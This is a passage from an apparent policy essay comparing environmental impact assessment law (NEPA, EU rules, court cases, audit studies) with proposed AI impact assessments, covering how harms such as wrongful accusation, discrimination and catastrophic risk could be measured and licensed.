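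A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological damage. Its members already reported anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. The group also feared for the surrounding towns, because teachers, doctors and businesses might not want to settle near the plant. The NRC declined to take evidence on either point. A federal appeals court sided with the residents, reasoning that NEPA covers effects on health and that psychological health is part of health.

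In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the residents' argument. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the argument was appealing but skipped a step. NEPA requires agencies to study *environmental* effects, and Congress meant the physical environment. An effect therefore counts only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" with a physical change.

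The NRC had studied the physical changes the restart would cause, including low-level radiation, extra fog from the cooling towers and warm water in the Susquehanna River. The residents' distress was a less direct effect. The restart would create a risk of an accident, the residents would perceive that risk, and the perception would make them ill. The court held that this chain was too long for NEPA because a risk, by definition, hasn't happened in the physical world. The court said harm from an actual accident would be "an entirely different case", and the NRC had considered that too.

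The court was also worried about keeping assessments manageable. Agencies would have to acquire psychiatric expertise they otherwise did not need. They would also struggle to distinguish illness caused by a risk from illness caused by dislike of a policy. Neighbours had already tried to use NEPA against a jail and low-income housing, citing the risk of crime. The court thought such disagreements belonged in politics.

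In one of the court's hypothetical examples, the federal health department makes its rules for hospitals so strict that many close and sick people can no longer afford care. Many might die, but the department wouldn't need an impact statement, because the deaths would not result from a change in the physical environment. The court wrote, "The gravity of harm does not change its character." The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that wrongly denied payment for patients' treatment, so an AI law that copied NEPA's wording would exclude many of the harms it was meant to cover.

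Justice William Brennan wrote in a short concurrence that psychological injuries can also count under NEPA, for instance if they come from the direct sensory impact of a physical change. Constant noise from a new motorway would presumably qualify.

Dougherty (1983) found no serious fault with the result but concluded that the opinion left several questions open. The ruling interprets one statute, and the court invited Congress to give more explicit instructions if it wanted the statute to require more. Lawmakers can therefore write an AI law that covers fear, humiliation and exclusion. They would still have to address the court's practical concern about how an agency could assess such harms without being overwhelmed.

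### What a factory provides and an algorithm may not

#### A baseline

An impact is the difference between the world with a project and the world without it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes impact assessment as partly a thought experiment, because nobody can observe both worlds. The thought experiment is fairly easy for a river, since a chemist can sample the water before a factory opens and upstream of the factory afterwards.

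A baseline can also be easy to set for a program that takes over a decision people already make. An employer can give the same 1,000 applications to a CV filter and to its recruiters, then compare the results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a scoring guide for outside reviewers that calls for this kind of baseline, made up of the existing process and some simpler non-AI alternatives.

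A baseline for public debate is much harder to establish. Suppose an authority fears that a video platform's new recommendation algorithm will make politics more hostile. The authority would need to know how hostile politics would become over the next five years without the algorithm. In that time there may be two elections and a recession, and rival platforms will change their own algorithms.

If the platform released the algorithm in half the country first, the other half would feel its effects as well, because people in the two halves read each other's posts and vote in the same elections. Comparing the halves would therefore not measure the algorithm's full effect, though the same method would work for a drug.

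#### A boundary in space

People who live near a power station know that they do, and an assessor can draw a circle on a map and count them. *Measuring Justice*, from Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, raises the question of where the equivalent boundary would be for an algorithm. Effects are easier to observe in one community than across a region or the world, and a decision in one place can affect people in another.

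Privacy illustrates the problem because a person can lose it without dealing with the system at all. If 10,000 customers let an insurer see their health records and phone locations, the insurer's model can learn which patterns of movement go with illness. It can then guess at the health of a customer who shared only their location and had no say in what the others disclosed.

An assessor can often fix this by drawing the boundary around groups of people instead of an area. Some health assessments already do this. *Human health ensuring a high level of protection*, guidance from the International Association for Impact Assessment, includes a tool for deciding which population groups an EIA should consider. A benefits office knows who its claimants are, so it has a boundary even if they live all over the country.

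A general-purpose model has no such list. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that an assessment should reach beyond a single component to the larger system in which it does harm. That is right, because a model may do nothing harmful until somebody connects it to police records, but the wider scope makes the assessment's boundary harder to find. *Governing Hyperobjects* goes further and describes AI as a "hyperobject", something like global warming whose scale in space and time exceeds our usual concepts. The label may suit AI as a whole, but it would be a poor reason for a city not to check how its parking-fine software treats people.

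#### A traceable cause

A wrongful accusation usually leaves evidence of how it happened. If face recognition software matches the wrong man to shop camera footage and the police arrest him, a lawyer can find the match, the officer who trusted it and the record of the man's time in jail. The software is only part of the cause, since an officer could have checked the man's alibi, but its role in the arrest is clear.

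With manipulation, by contrast, there may be no single message or company to blame for the harm. Before an election, a data broker might sell profiles to a consultancy, the consultancy might use a general-purpose model to write messages, and a campaign might pay a platform to show them. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls this a problem of "many hands" and finds it at three levels: the components of a system, the people within an organisation, and the network of organisations using similar systems. Each message may do almost nothing on its own, but millions of them cause harm, perhaps years later.

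Environmental regulators already deal with harm that builds up from many sources, as with the Irish sheep farms and, on a larger scale, climate change. They can limit the smoke from every chimney, and assess a new chimney together with those already there, without proving which one caused which child's asthma. An AI authority could also regulate each company's contribution without proving its exact effect, but it would need to measure that contribution. Nobody has a good way to do this for persuasion, which can't be added up in tonnes as smoke can.

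#### Agreement that the effect is bad

People argue about whether a factory's jobs are worth the mercury it puts in a river, but they agree that the mercury is a harm.

With AI, people may not agree on what counts as a harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a report on algorithmic impact assessment, describes a "specification dilemma": a system can do harm when it fails and also when it works exactly as intended. Inaccurate face recognition leads to wrongful arrests, but even a perfectly accurate system lets the police identify everyone at a demonstration, so some people stay at home. Fixing the errors would reduce wrongful arrests but also make the surveillance more effective, and some voters would see that surveillance as the whole reason to buy the system.

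People disagree more sharply about harm to public debate. Suppose a platform's software removes posts that cast doubt on an election result. Some people would see this as protection from lies and others as censorship. An authority that could refuse software for damaging public debate would have to take a side. It would also belong to a government that had just won an election or was about to fight one, so its decision could also damage public debate.

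### A fraud model and a million claimants

Environmental impact assessment measures different harms in different units, such as decibels for noise and hectares for lost habitat, and an official weighs them. For wrongful accusation, the obvious unit is a false flag, meaning an honest person whom the system marks as suspicious. False flags are easy to count in a test where the right answers are known, but the count leaves many questions unanswered.

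Suppose a model checks 1,000,000 benefit claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. It catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants. A vendor could reasonably call this model accurate.

The model correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claimants. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 honest claimants, which is 49,500 people. About 85% of the 58,500 people it flags have therefore done nothing wrong. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces a large number of errors.

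Now suppose the mistakes fall unevenly. A fifth of the claimants, perhaps people with irregular working hours, face a false-positive rate of 10%, and the rest face 3.75%. If fraud is equally common in both groups, the figures are:

| Claimants | Honest claimants | False-positive rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with irregular hours | 198,000 | 10% | 19,800 |
| Everyone else | 792,000 | 3.75% | 29,700 |
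| All | 990,000 | 5% | 49,500 |

The average false-flag rate is still 5%, and the total is still 49,500 false flags. But the fifth of claimants with irregular hours now get 40% of them, so an honest person in that group is more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as an honest person with regular hours.

Suppose a law defines a false-positive rate above 6% as significant. If the threshold applies to the average rate, the model passes in both versions, and the office never has to find out who bears the mistakes. If it applies to the rate for the worst-off group, the model fails in the second version. The average seems the wrong choice, because an office could make a model look better by reducing false positives only for people who already face few of them.

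A threshold based on the worst-off group is difficult because somebody has to choose the groups. An opponent could keep dividing the claimants until some tiny group did badly by chance. In a group of 20 honest claimants, three false flags make a rate of 15%. The law would need to name the main groups in advance and set a minimum size for any others.

Neither rate measures how many people the model harms. A town with 10,000 claimants could use the same model and produce about 495 false flags, with the same percentages. A threshold based on the total would separate the town from the country, but it would encourage project splitting. A hundred such towns could each buy the model and stay below a limit of 1,000 false flags, while together producing all 49,500.

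The law should probably use different measures at different stages. For screening, it could count the total across every office that uses the same model, and also require an assessment if any large group's rate looks high. For the consent decision, the limit should apply to the worst-off group, because treating many people well doesn't make it fair to treat others badly. The total would still matter when the authority compared the model with its alternatives.

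Suppose a stricter setting caught 60% of the fraud but wrongly flagged only 1% of honest claimants. It would catch 3,000 fewer fraudulent claimants and wrongly flag 39,600 fewer honest ones. The arithmetic can't settle whether that is a good exchange, and reasonable people will disagree.

Repeated use also affects how much harm each claimant bears. If the office runs the model every year and it makes the same mistakes each time, the same 49,500 people face ten investigations in ten years. If the mistakes fell at random, the yearly total would be the same, but far more people would face one or two investigations each.

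### Who decides what counts as an impact

The number of false flags is also only a proxy for harm, because the harm depends on how the office responds. With the same model and error rate, 49,500 false flags are a nuisance if the office phones people about a missing payslip, but thousands of people may be unable to pay their rent if it stops payments before checking.

Metcalf and colleagues build their main argument on this gap. A harm is something that happens to people, such as missing out on a job. An "impact" is a measurement that an institution has agreed to use as a proxy for that harm, such as a difference in error rates between men and women. Metcalf and colleagues call impacts "constructed", meaning that someone had to define and negotiate them, not that they are imaginary.

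EIA also has to infer harm from what it can measure. An environmental report might give the level of a chemical in groundwater, but people care about whether their children will get ill. Chemists, doctors and psychologists have spent decades studying how such measurements relate to harm, and they sometimes got it wrong. Regulators once permitted levels of lead that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural effects. AI assessments have much less research of this kind to draw on.

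People tend to measure what they already know how to measure. Fairness researchers have produced many ways to compare error rates, and in the United States they have concentrated on the groups that employment discrimination law protects. Companies have good reason to measure those disparities because they could be sued over them, but nobody has a similar reason to count the hours people spend proving that a computer is wrong.

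In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, the child welfare office uses a scoring tool to help staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. As designed, the tool predicted whether someone would report the child again if the office did not investigate, and whether the child would go into foster care if it did. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's criticism that these are predictions of what neighbours and officials will do, not of abuse itself.

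If neighbours report poor families more readily than rich ones, the tool will correctly predict more reports about poor families. A test of its accuracy would show no error, and abuse in a family that nobody reports would appear in neither the prediction nor the test. The tool has had technical, ethical and social scientific audits, so the problem isn't due to a lack of scrutiny.

Metcalf and colleagues call the general problem the "assessor's regress". To know whether an assessment is complete, an assessor needs a list of the possible harms, but the usual way to get that list is to do an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that engineers, regulators and affected communities must agree on which harms to measure, and that an outside body must have the power to demand changes.

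The point about power is convincing, and it supports a go/no-go stage. Metcalf and colleagues' reliance on consensus is less convincing. They say a regulator can't decide by itself what an assessment should include, but a company that needs permission has to know what it must prove, and the people most eager to sell a system could block any consensus they disliked. A regulator could consult widely, publish a list of required measurements and revise it every year. The list would be incomplete, as EIA's lists are, but the affected people could at least see what was missing.

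*Assembling Accountability* takes a more practical approach to the same problem. It compares five existing kinds of impact assessment and finds ten components common to all of them, including a triggering event, public consultation, the choice of assessors, and redress for harm. It also lists ways each component can fail. For instance, converting harms to a common measure always leaves some out.

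Its example is Menlo Park, California, where the city council commissioned a fiscal impact assessment of a proposed development in 2016. Consultants converted the likely effects on schools, street safety and jobs into a single number, the effect on the city's budget. Data & Society acknowledges that this let the council compare very different things. But a crowded classroom and a slow ambulance can cost a city the same amount even though a family would not consider them equally bad.

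### Harm to people who never met the system

Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, and argues that even a perfect count of harmed individuals would miss the societal harm. If a biased face recognition system leads to discrimination against a Black man, he suffers individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in his position. The societal harm is that everyone, including people the system never scanned, now lives in a society that treats its citizens unequally. Similarly, people who never go to court still have an interest in honest courts.

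Treating societal harm as a separate category may count the same harm twice. The rule of law is probably the best case for keeping it separate. If an agency uses a system whose decisions its own staff can't explain, citizens lose some of their ability to hold the agency to account, even if every decision so far has been correct.

Smuha gives three reasons why lawsuits by individuals won't deal with this kind of harm. A voter may never find out that a campaign used a secret profile to target her. If she does, the harm to her may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer. She may also have agreed to the profiling by clicking through the terms of a free quiz, although her consent doesn't cover the harm to other voters.

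Smuha's remedies come from environmental law, which protects something everyone shares. They include mandatory impact assessments with public comment and an agency that gathers independent information about AI's effects, as the European Environment Agency does for air and water. People would also have rights to information, participation and access to the courts without having to show that a system had harmed them personally.

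The right to go to court could matter a great deal, because American courts have been unwilling to recognise algorithmic harms as something they can rule on. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) argues that an assessment law could help by creating procedural rights. For example, a tenants' group that couldn't prove how a screening program had harmed its members might still be able to show that the assessment never mentioned tenants.

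Smuha's proposals don't solve the problem of measurement, though. Smuha accepts that an oil spill is easier to measure than damage to the rule of law, and suggests breaking the rule of law into concrete elements, as the World Justice Project's index does for whole countries. A national index is too coarse to detect the effect of one benefits program. But the elements could make a useful checklist, because an authority can find out before the system goes into use whether people will get reasons for a decision, whether they can appeal to a human, and how long an appeal will take.

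### Harm that nobody predicted

An assessment made in advance can cover only the harms that somebody thought of. In May 2019, Christian Sandvig, who directed a centre on ethics and computing at the University of Michigan, told Canadian members of parliament that some harms of algorithms are foreseeable and others are not, and that he worried the unforeseeable group was "quite large" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2019). He said that many scandals involved results that no one would have wanted.

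Unintended harms can still be foreseeable, just as an engineer can often foresee a bridge collapse that no one wants. Some AI scandals happened because nobody ran an obvious test, and a mandatory assessment would help prevent similar ones. But when social networks were new, it would have been much harder to predict how people would use them ten years later.

Sandvig preferred a kind of audit that campaigners developed to expose discrimination in housing and jobs. Two testers, one black and one white, ask the same landlord for a flat. Different answers are evidence of discrimination, even if nobody knows what the landlord was thinking. Researchers can do the same with software by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

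An authority could require these tests before release as well as afterwards. They are cheap to run and don't depend on the company's explanation of how its system works. But the auditors have to decide what to vary. If they send in pairs of applications that differ only in the name, they won't discover that the program rejects everyone who took a year off to care for a parent.

The sensible response to harms that nobody can foresee is to limit how much damage they can do before somebody notices. At the go/no-go stage, an authority could approve a system for 5,000 people, and then for 50,000 if complaints and error rates stayed low. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) separates tests of a model by itself, which can flag potential harms, from studies that show how those harms appear in society. Only the tests are possible before anyone uses the system, so a small first release would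 let the authority begin the studies.

Staged approval works badly for harms that appear slowly or only at full scale. A recommendation algorithm that changes how a country argues about politics might have no visible effect on 5,000 people.

### Unlikely catastrophes

Catastrophes pose the opposite problem, because the authority can measure the harm but lacks a reliable estimate of its probability. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the harm would be entirely physical, and nobody would dispute that the deaths were bad or what unit to count them in.

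Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, which most people would consider significant. But one expert might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, which would change the expected number of deaths to 10,000 or 1. A significance test is unreliable if its result depends this much on which expert the authority consults.

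Nuclear power has a similar problem, despite decades of engineering data. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC concluded that the risk at the undamaged reactor had not changed significantly since its 1972 impact statement. Residents thought the risk was much greater. The NRC may have been right, but one year of operation without an accident could not have settled the disagreement.

Small risks also add up. If each new model carried a 0.1% chance of disaster, an authority might approve every one, but fifty such models would together carry a risk of almost 5%. This resembles the project-splitting problem, except that it can arise even when no company is trying to avoid review. The authority would need to limit the total risk and find a way to divide that limit among companies, each of which would want as large a share as possible.

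The EU habitats test, applied only to a few named harms, would let an authority act without knowing the exact probability of harm. The authority would judge a model's dangerous abilities and the developer's safeguards, both of which it can test to some extent, instead of trying to decide whether the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. It would sometimes refuse a model that would have been harmless.

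### Assessments that already go beyond the physical

Supporters of the environmental model can fairly reply that it has always covered more than pollution. The European directive covers population and human health, cultural heritage and the landscape as well as soil and water. American impact statements can include damage to archaeological sites, changes in traffic and whether the affected communities have suffered environmental harm before. Authorities also refuse wind turbines for spoiling the beauty of a valley, although nobody can measure that beauty in physical units.

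Officials can assess a harm that has no natural unit by using expert judgement, public comment and descriptions such as "minor" and "major", provided that they explain their reasoning. IAIA's health guidance, for instance, contains models for judging how sensitive a population is, how large a change would be, and how significant the result is.

But a valley is a fixed place that an assessor can visit. EIA has also been less successful at assessing effects on a way of life. The study of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, one of the first under NEPA, considered ecological effects on people and wildlife. Inuit leaders feared that the project and its incoming workers would change their whole way of life, but the study did not fully examine this, according to Data & Society. The study ultimately served to justify the pipeline.

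Social and human rights impact assessments exist partly to fill such gaps. A human rights assessment can rank effects on a severity scale without converting them to a common unit, so that torture ranks above a slow complaints process, however many people the slow process affects. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, include such a scale among the lessons for AI and mention a "no-go clause", under which nobody may build, buy or use a system if the assessment finds it too risky.

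But these assessments have a poor record of stopping anything. In 2018 Facebook commissioned one on its role in Myanmar, where violence had driven some 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and found effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. One risk they described was that accounts spreading hate speech "may not be identified and removed". Data & Society points out that the report never used the word "refugee".

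The language of rights had made the harm more abstract, a problem Metcalf and colleagues warn about. The larger failure was that the assessment came after the violence, no law required it, and Facebook itself decided which recommendations to follow. Facebook did remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, and the report and public pressure may have contributed. A similar assessment before Facebook expanded in Myanmar, with an outside authority able to block the expansion, could have been far more useful, though the assessors would have had to foresee the violence.

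AI assessments also lack a shared method. Skoric and colleagues cite a review of 38 of them that found little coherence on key aspects. Some cover bias in data, while others focus on consultation or privacy. A company free to choose among the 38 could pick one that doesn't cover its system's worst feature.

#### Rights as fixed limits

A stronger reply is that some rights don't need weighing. Suppose a law says that no one may lose a benefit because of a computer's flag until a person has checked the evidence and the claimant has had a chance to answer. An authority can check whether a benefits office's procedure complies without working out how many caught fraudsters are worth one wrongly accused claimant.

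Fixed limits can cover discrimination too. A law could require that no large group's false-positive rate be more than one and a half times any other group's. The fraud model with rates of 10% and 3.75% would fail, however much money it saved. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, the result would depend on how discrimination was measured, so lawmakers would have to choose the measure in advance.

The decision can't rest on rights alone. Most rights allow some interference if there is a good enough reason, so someone still has to weigh the interference against the reason for it. Rights also conflict, as when one person's free speech exposes another to threats. Because individuals usually hold them, rights cover harm to a wrongly accused claimant much better than damage to public debate. Smuha makes this last point but still treats human rights as essential.

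### Which breaks lawmakers can repair

The harms differ so much that a single verdict on "non-physical harm" would be wrong for most of them:

| Harm | Main weakness in the comparison | Best available repair | Could it justify a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Disagreement about the right measure | A measure and a group limit set in advance | Yes |
| Wrongful accusation | False flags don't show what happens next | Limits on errors, plus a human check before any penalty | Yes |
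| Loss of privacy | No clear boundary or unit | Limits on the data and uses allowed | Yes, for listed uses |
| Manipulation | Many causes, and no way to add them up | Bans on specified techniques | Sometimes |
| Damage to public debate | No baseline, and no agreement on what is bad | Monitoring and access for researchers | Rarely |
| Unlikely catastrophe | No reliable probability | Named harms, with the burden on the developer | Yes, but with some mistaken refusals |

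The lack of a geographic boundary is the easiest problem to fix, because an authority can list the affected groups instead of mapping an affected area. The lack of natural units is the next easiest, because thresholds can be set by convention, as the 300-megawatt threshold in environmental screening is. Causes are harder to trace, but environmental law has long regulated contributions to a shared problem, and an authority can do the same for AI wherever it can measure the contribution.

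Without a baseline, an authority sometimes can't justify refusing a deployment. For example, it can't responsibly refuse a recommendation algorithm for making politics worse if it can't estimate what politics would be like without the algorithm. It could still refuse the algorithm for a narrower harm that it can test, such as showing self-harm videos to children.

The comparison fails most seriously when people disagree about whether an effect is bad, because better science won't resolve that disagreement. Elected lawmakers can settle some of these disputes openly, as the EU did when it banned certain kinds of social scoring. If lawmakers leave the disputes to a licensing office, its officials will have to decide which kinds of political speech are harmful, one product at a time. A go/no-go stage should probably not try to answer that question, even though the damage may be real.

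## Who carries out the assessment, what it costs and whether it works

Someone has to measure a project's harms, such as the number of honest claimants a fraud model flags, and the party with the best information usually wants the project to go ahead. Environmental authorities have dealt with this conflict of interest for more than fifty years. Their assessments have taken a lot of time and money, and the evidence that they change many decisions is weaker than their popularity suggests.

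### Who writes the report and who checks it

In Europe, a company that wants to open a quarry usually pays a consulting firm to write its environmental report. In the United States, contractors often do much of the work on an agency's impact statement. Since 2023, American law has also let applicants prepare the document themselves under the agency's supervision.

A consultant has some reason to be honest, because the authority can reject a poor report. But the consultant also wants the quarry company's next contract, and can favour the company without lying. If the quarry might need between 40 and 90 lorries a day, the consultant can assume 50, and make similarly convenient assumptions about dust and groundwater. Each assumption would be defensible, but together they would make the quarry's impact look smaller than it is likely to be.

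The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year randomised experiment with 473 plants. Some plants chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.

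Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. All the auditors were independent companies, so formal independence wasn't enough to ensure accurate reports. Assessors of AI systems have far more room for generous judgement than auditors who can measure smoke with an instrument.

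In environmental assessment, the authority reviews the finished report with help from specialist bodies. A small council may review only one large wind farm proposal in ten years, so it relies heavily on that help to spot assumptions that favour the developer.

If opponents sue, judges mostly check whether the authority followed the procedure, considered the important effects and explained its decision rationally. They don't redo fieldwork such as counting deer. A court may send back a report that ignored groundwater, but it is much less likely to reject the report's estimate of 50 lorries.

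### How far an assessment has to reach

In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to check even less. The federal Surface Transportation Board had studied and approved an 88-mile railway that seven Utah counties wanted, mainly to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the board should also have studied the extra oil drilling at one end of the route and the refining at the other.

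All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises the two main holdings: the appeals court did not give the board the substantial deference that NEPA requires, and it was wrong to make the board consider projects separate from the railway in time and place.

According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the court also recognised that a judge doesn't always have to suspend a project's approval while the agency corrects a flawed study. This matters to opponents because suspension gives them most of their power to delay a project.

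Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Five justices joined the main opinion, which sums up judicial review under NEPA in one word, "Deference" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the result "follows inexorably from our precedent". The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about whether the decision is a major shift.

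The rule about separate projects would be a serious problem in an AI law. When a bank uses a general-purpose model to assess loans, it does so after the developer has released the model, in a different place and under a different regulator. If the developer's assessment could leave out everything its customers do, it would leave out most of the harm. The court's position makes some sense, since a railway regulator knows little about refineries and could spend years studying connected projects. But an AI statute should require the assessment to cover foreseeable uses by customers, at least for the most serious harms.

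If courts deferred to an AI regulator, they would be less likely to overturn a refusal based on thin but reasonable evidence, or to question an approval based on the developer's own optimistic report.

### The price in years, pages and lawsuits

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,276 impact statements that American agencies completed from 2010 to 2018. The statements took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. The council also found that final statements averaged more than 600 pages. The median time had fallen to a little over two years by 2024, according to the council's later figures.

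Environmental impact statements are fairly cheap compared with the projects they assess. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement over the previous decade, although a few very large studies raised the average to $6.6 million. Delay usually costs more. For example, a company that expects to earn $30 million a year from a power line postpones $60 million of income if the review adds two years.

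Estimates of how often people sue vary widely because researchers count different things. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) found a lawsuit for about one in 450 NEPA decisions, but most of those decisions were routine exclusions that were unlikely to be challenged. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) covered only 355 major projects with full impact statements and found lawsuits against 28% of them, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

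The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, found in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) that agencies won about 80% of 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. The Administrative Conference's remark that agencies frequently lose suggests a worse record, but losing one case in five is still enough to worry an official. On average, the cases ended 4.2 years after the agency had finished its review, so a project could lose its investors even if the agency won.

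An agency that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to write for the judge. Another 200 pages on a rare beetle may add nothing to the decision, but they make it harder for an opponent to argue that the agency overlooked the species.

In 2023, Congress tried to make environmental reviews shorter and faster. An environmental impact statement now has a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and the agency has two years to finish it. The smaller environmental assessment has limits of 75 pages and one year. The page limits exclude appendices, so agencies may move excess detail there. If an agency misses its deadline, the applicant can ask a court to set a new one.

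Under a law Congress passed in 2025, an applicant who pays 125% of the expected cost of a review is entitled to a full environmental impact statement within one year. The same year, the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, leaving each agency to rely on the statute and its own procedures.

The European Union has been slower to act, and its plans are milder. The Council and the Parliament have yet to agree on them. One proposal, a single point of contact, would let a company that now sends the same bird survey to four offices send it to just one, but wouldn't change what the survey has to cover.

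These cutbacks suggest that an AI law would eventually face the same backlash unless it included a deadline, a page limit and some restraint on lawsuits, though they don't prove that assessment was a mistake.

### Does assessment change decisions?

Assessment seems to change the details of projects more often than it changes whether they are approved. *Environmental impact assessment: Retrospect and prospect* (Jay, Jones and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the research and concluded that EIA had only a limited influence on development decisions. Authorities might move a road away from a pond or restrict working hours, but they rarely rejected a project because of its assessment report.

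The predictions in impact statements are also less reliable than the statements' length suggests. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987), in *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking*, compared 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements with what later happened. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate, but few were plainly wrong, mainly because forecasts such as "some reduction in water quality" are hard to contradict. A go/no-go decision needs forecasts that can be proved wrong, such as "the model will wrongly flag fewer than 2% of honest claimants".

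Some of the benefit may come before anyone writes an impact statement. In the United States, applicants can avoid the full statement by committing to measures that reduce harm, so its cost gives them a reason to design a cleaner project. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen calls the full statement a "penalty default", an automatic outcome unpleasant enough that people cooperate to avoid it. If that's right, studies that count refusals or compare decisions with reports miss much of the law's effect.

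Nobody has measured the whole effect well, because researchers can't see what a company would have built without the law. They could compare projects on either side of a threshold. If quarries of 26 hectares, which need a European assessment, did much less damage per hectare than those of 24, the assessment would be the likely reason. The comparison would fail if careless companies deliberately stayed at 24 hectares, and companies stay under thresholds often enough that researchers would have to check for this.

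### What companies do with a duty to assess

AI assessment would depend even more on the developer. Selbst proposed such assessments for police departments and, a few years later, considered in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* what private companies would do with them.

An outsider may be able to show that a hiring model favours men, but only the company knows which other training data it considered, what else it could have trained the model to predict, and why it rejected those options. So a regulator has to get this information from the company. Because systems differ so much, the law has to leave the company some freedom in how it answers.

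Selbst expects companies to use that freedom in line with their existing priorities, which scholars call "legal managerialism". The argument draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into how American employers responded to discrimination law. A company's compliance department treats a vague duty, such as avoiding unfair bias, as a risk of being sued. It creates a form and a training course, and perhaps appoints an ethics officer. Staff complete the form whether or not the model becomes any fairer, and in time judges accept the form as evidence that the company obeyed the law.

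Even without bad intentions, engineers whose job is to ship a product give less attention to questions about social harm than to questions about revenue. Research on privacy likewise found that companies took data security more seriously than their customers' privacy because a security breach had a clearer effect on profits.

A fixed questionnaire can make this worse by limiting what anyone considers. Selbst cites *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satirical paper about an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into food. A company could answer every question about bias by selecting people evenly across demographic groups, without considering whether it should kill anyone.

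Selbst separates two aims of assessment. He expects the first, making companies think about harm early, to work mostly in firms that already care. He considers the second, producing records from which regulators can learn, more realistic because it doesn't need everyone to comply fully. If 60 out of 100 hiring-software firms keep honest records, a regulator can still discover which kinds of training data cause trouble.

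That is much less reassuring for a go/no-go stage, because an authority that has to approve one particular product can't rely on good records from 60 other companies. The 40 bad records are probably for the systems it most needs to understand.

Selbst's main remedy is to write minimum standards for outcomes into the law, clearly enough that a company can't reinterpret them. A regulator can check "no large group's error rate may exceed 6%" more easily than "consider fairness". But companies may then stop improving once they reach 6%, and treat the regulator as an opponent. For a system that could wrongly stop someone's benefits, minimum standards seem worth having despite these drawbacks.

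Another suggestion is to borrow the shorter American environmental assessment. A company that uses a design regulators have already found adequate could skip most of the full study. This would save money and reward the use of tested designs, provided the new system really resembled the earlier one.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest test of what happens when companies decide whether a rule covers them. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

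The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this by how much weight the employer gives the tool's score, so identical software can fall on either side of the line:

| How an employer uses the same score | Does it need an audit? |
|---|---|
| It rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Yes |
| The score counts for 40%, the interview for 30% and experience for 30% | Yes |
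| The score counts for 30%, the interview for 40% and experience for 30% | No |
| The score can overrule a recruiter who wanted to hire someone | Yes |

Applicants can't know these percentages, and the city can learn them only by investigating. An employer can get out of the hiring law by changing how it describes its own decision process, whereas a quarry company can't make a 30-hectare site look like 20 hectares that way.

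In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

The findings don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have sent their notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses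 or restaurants.

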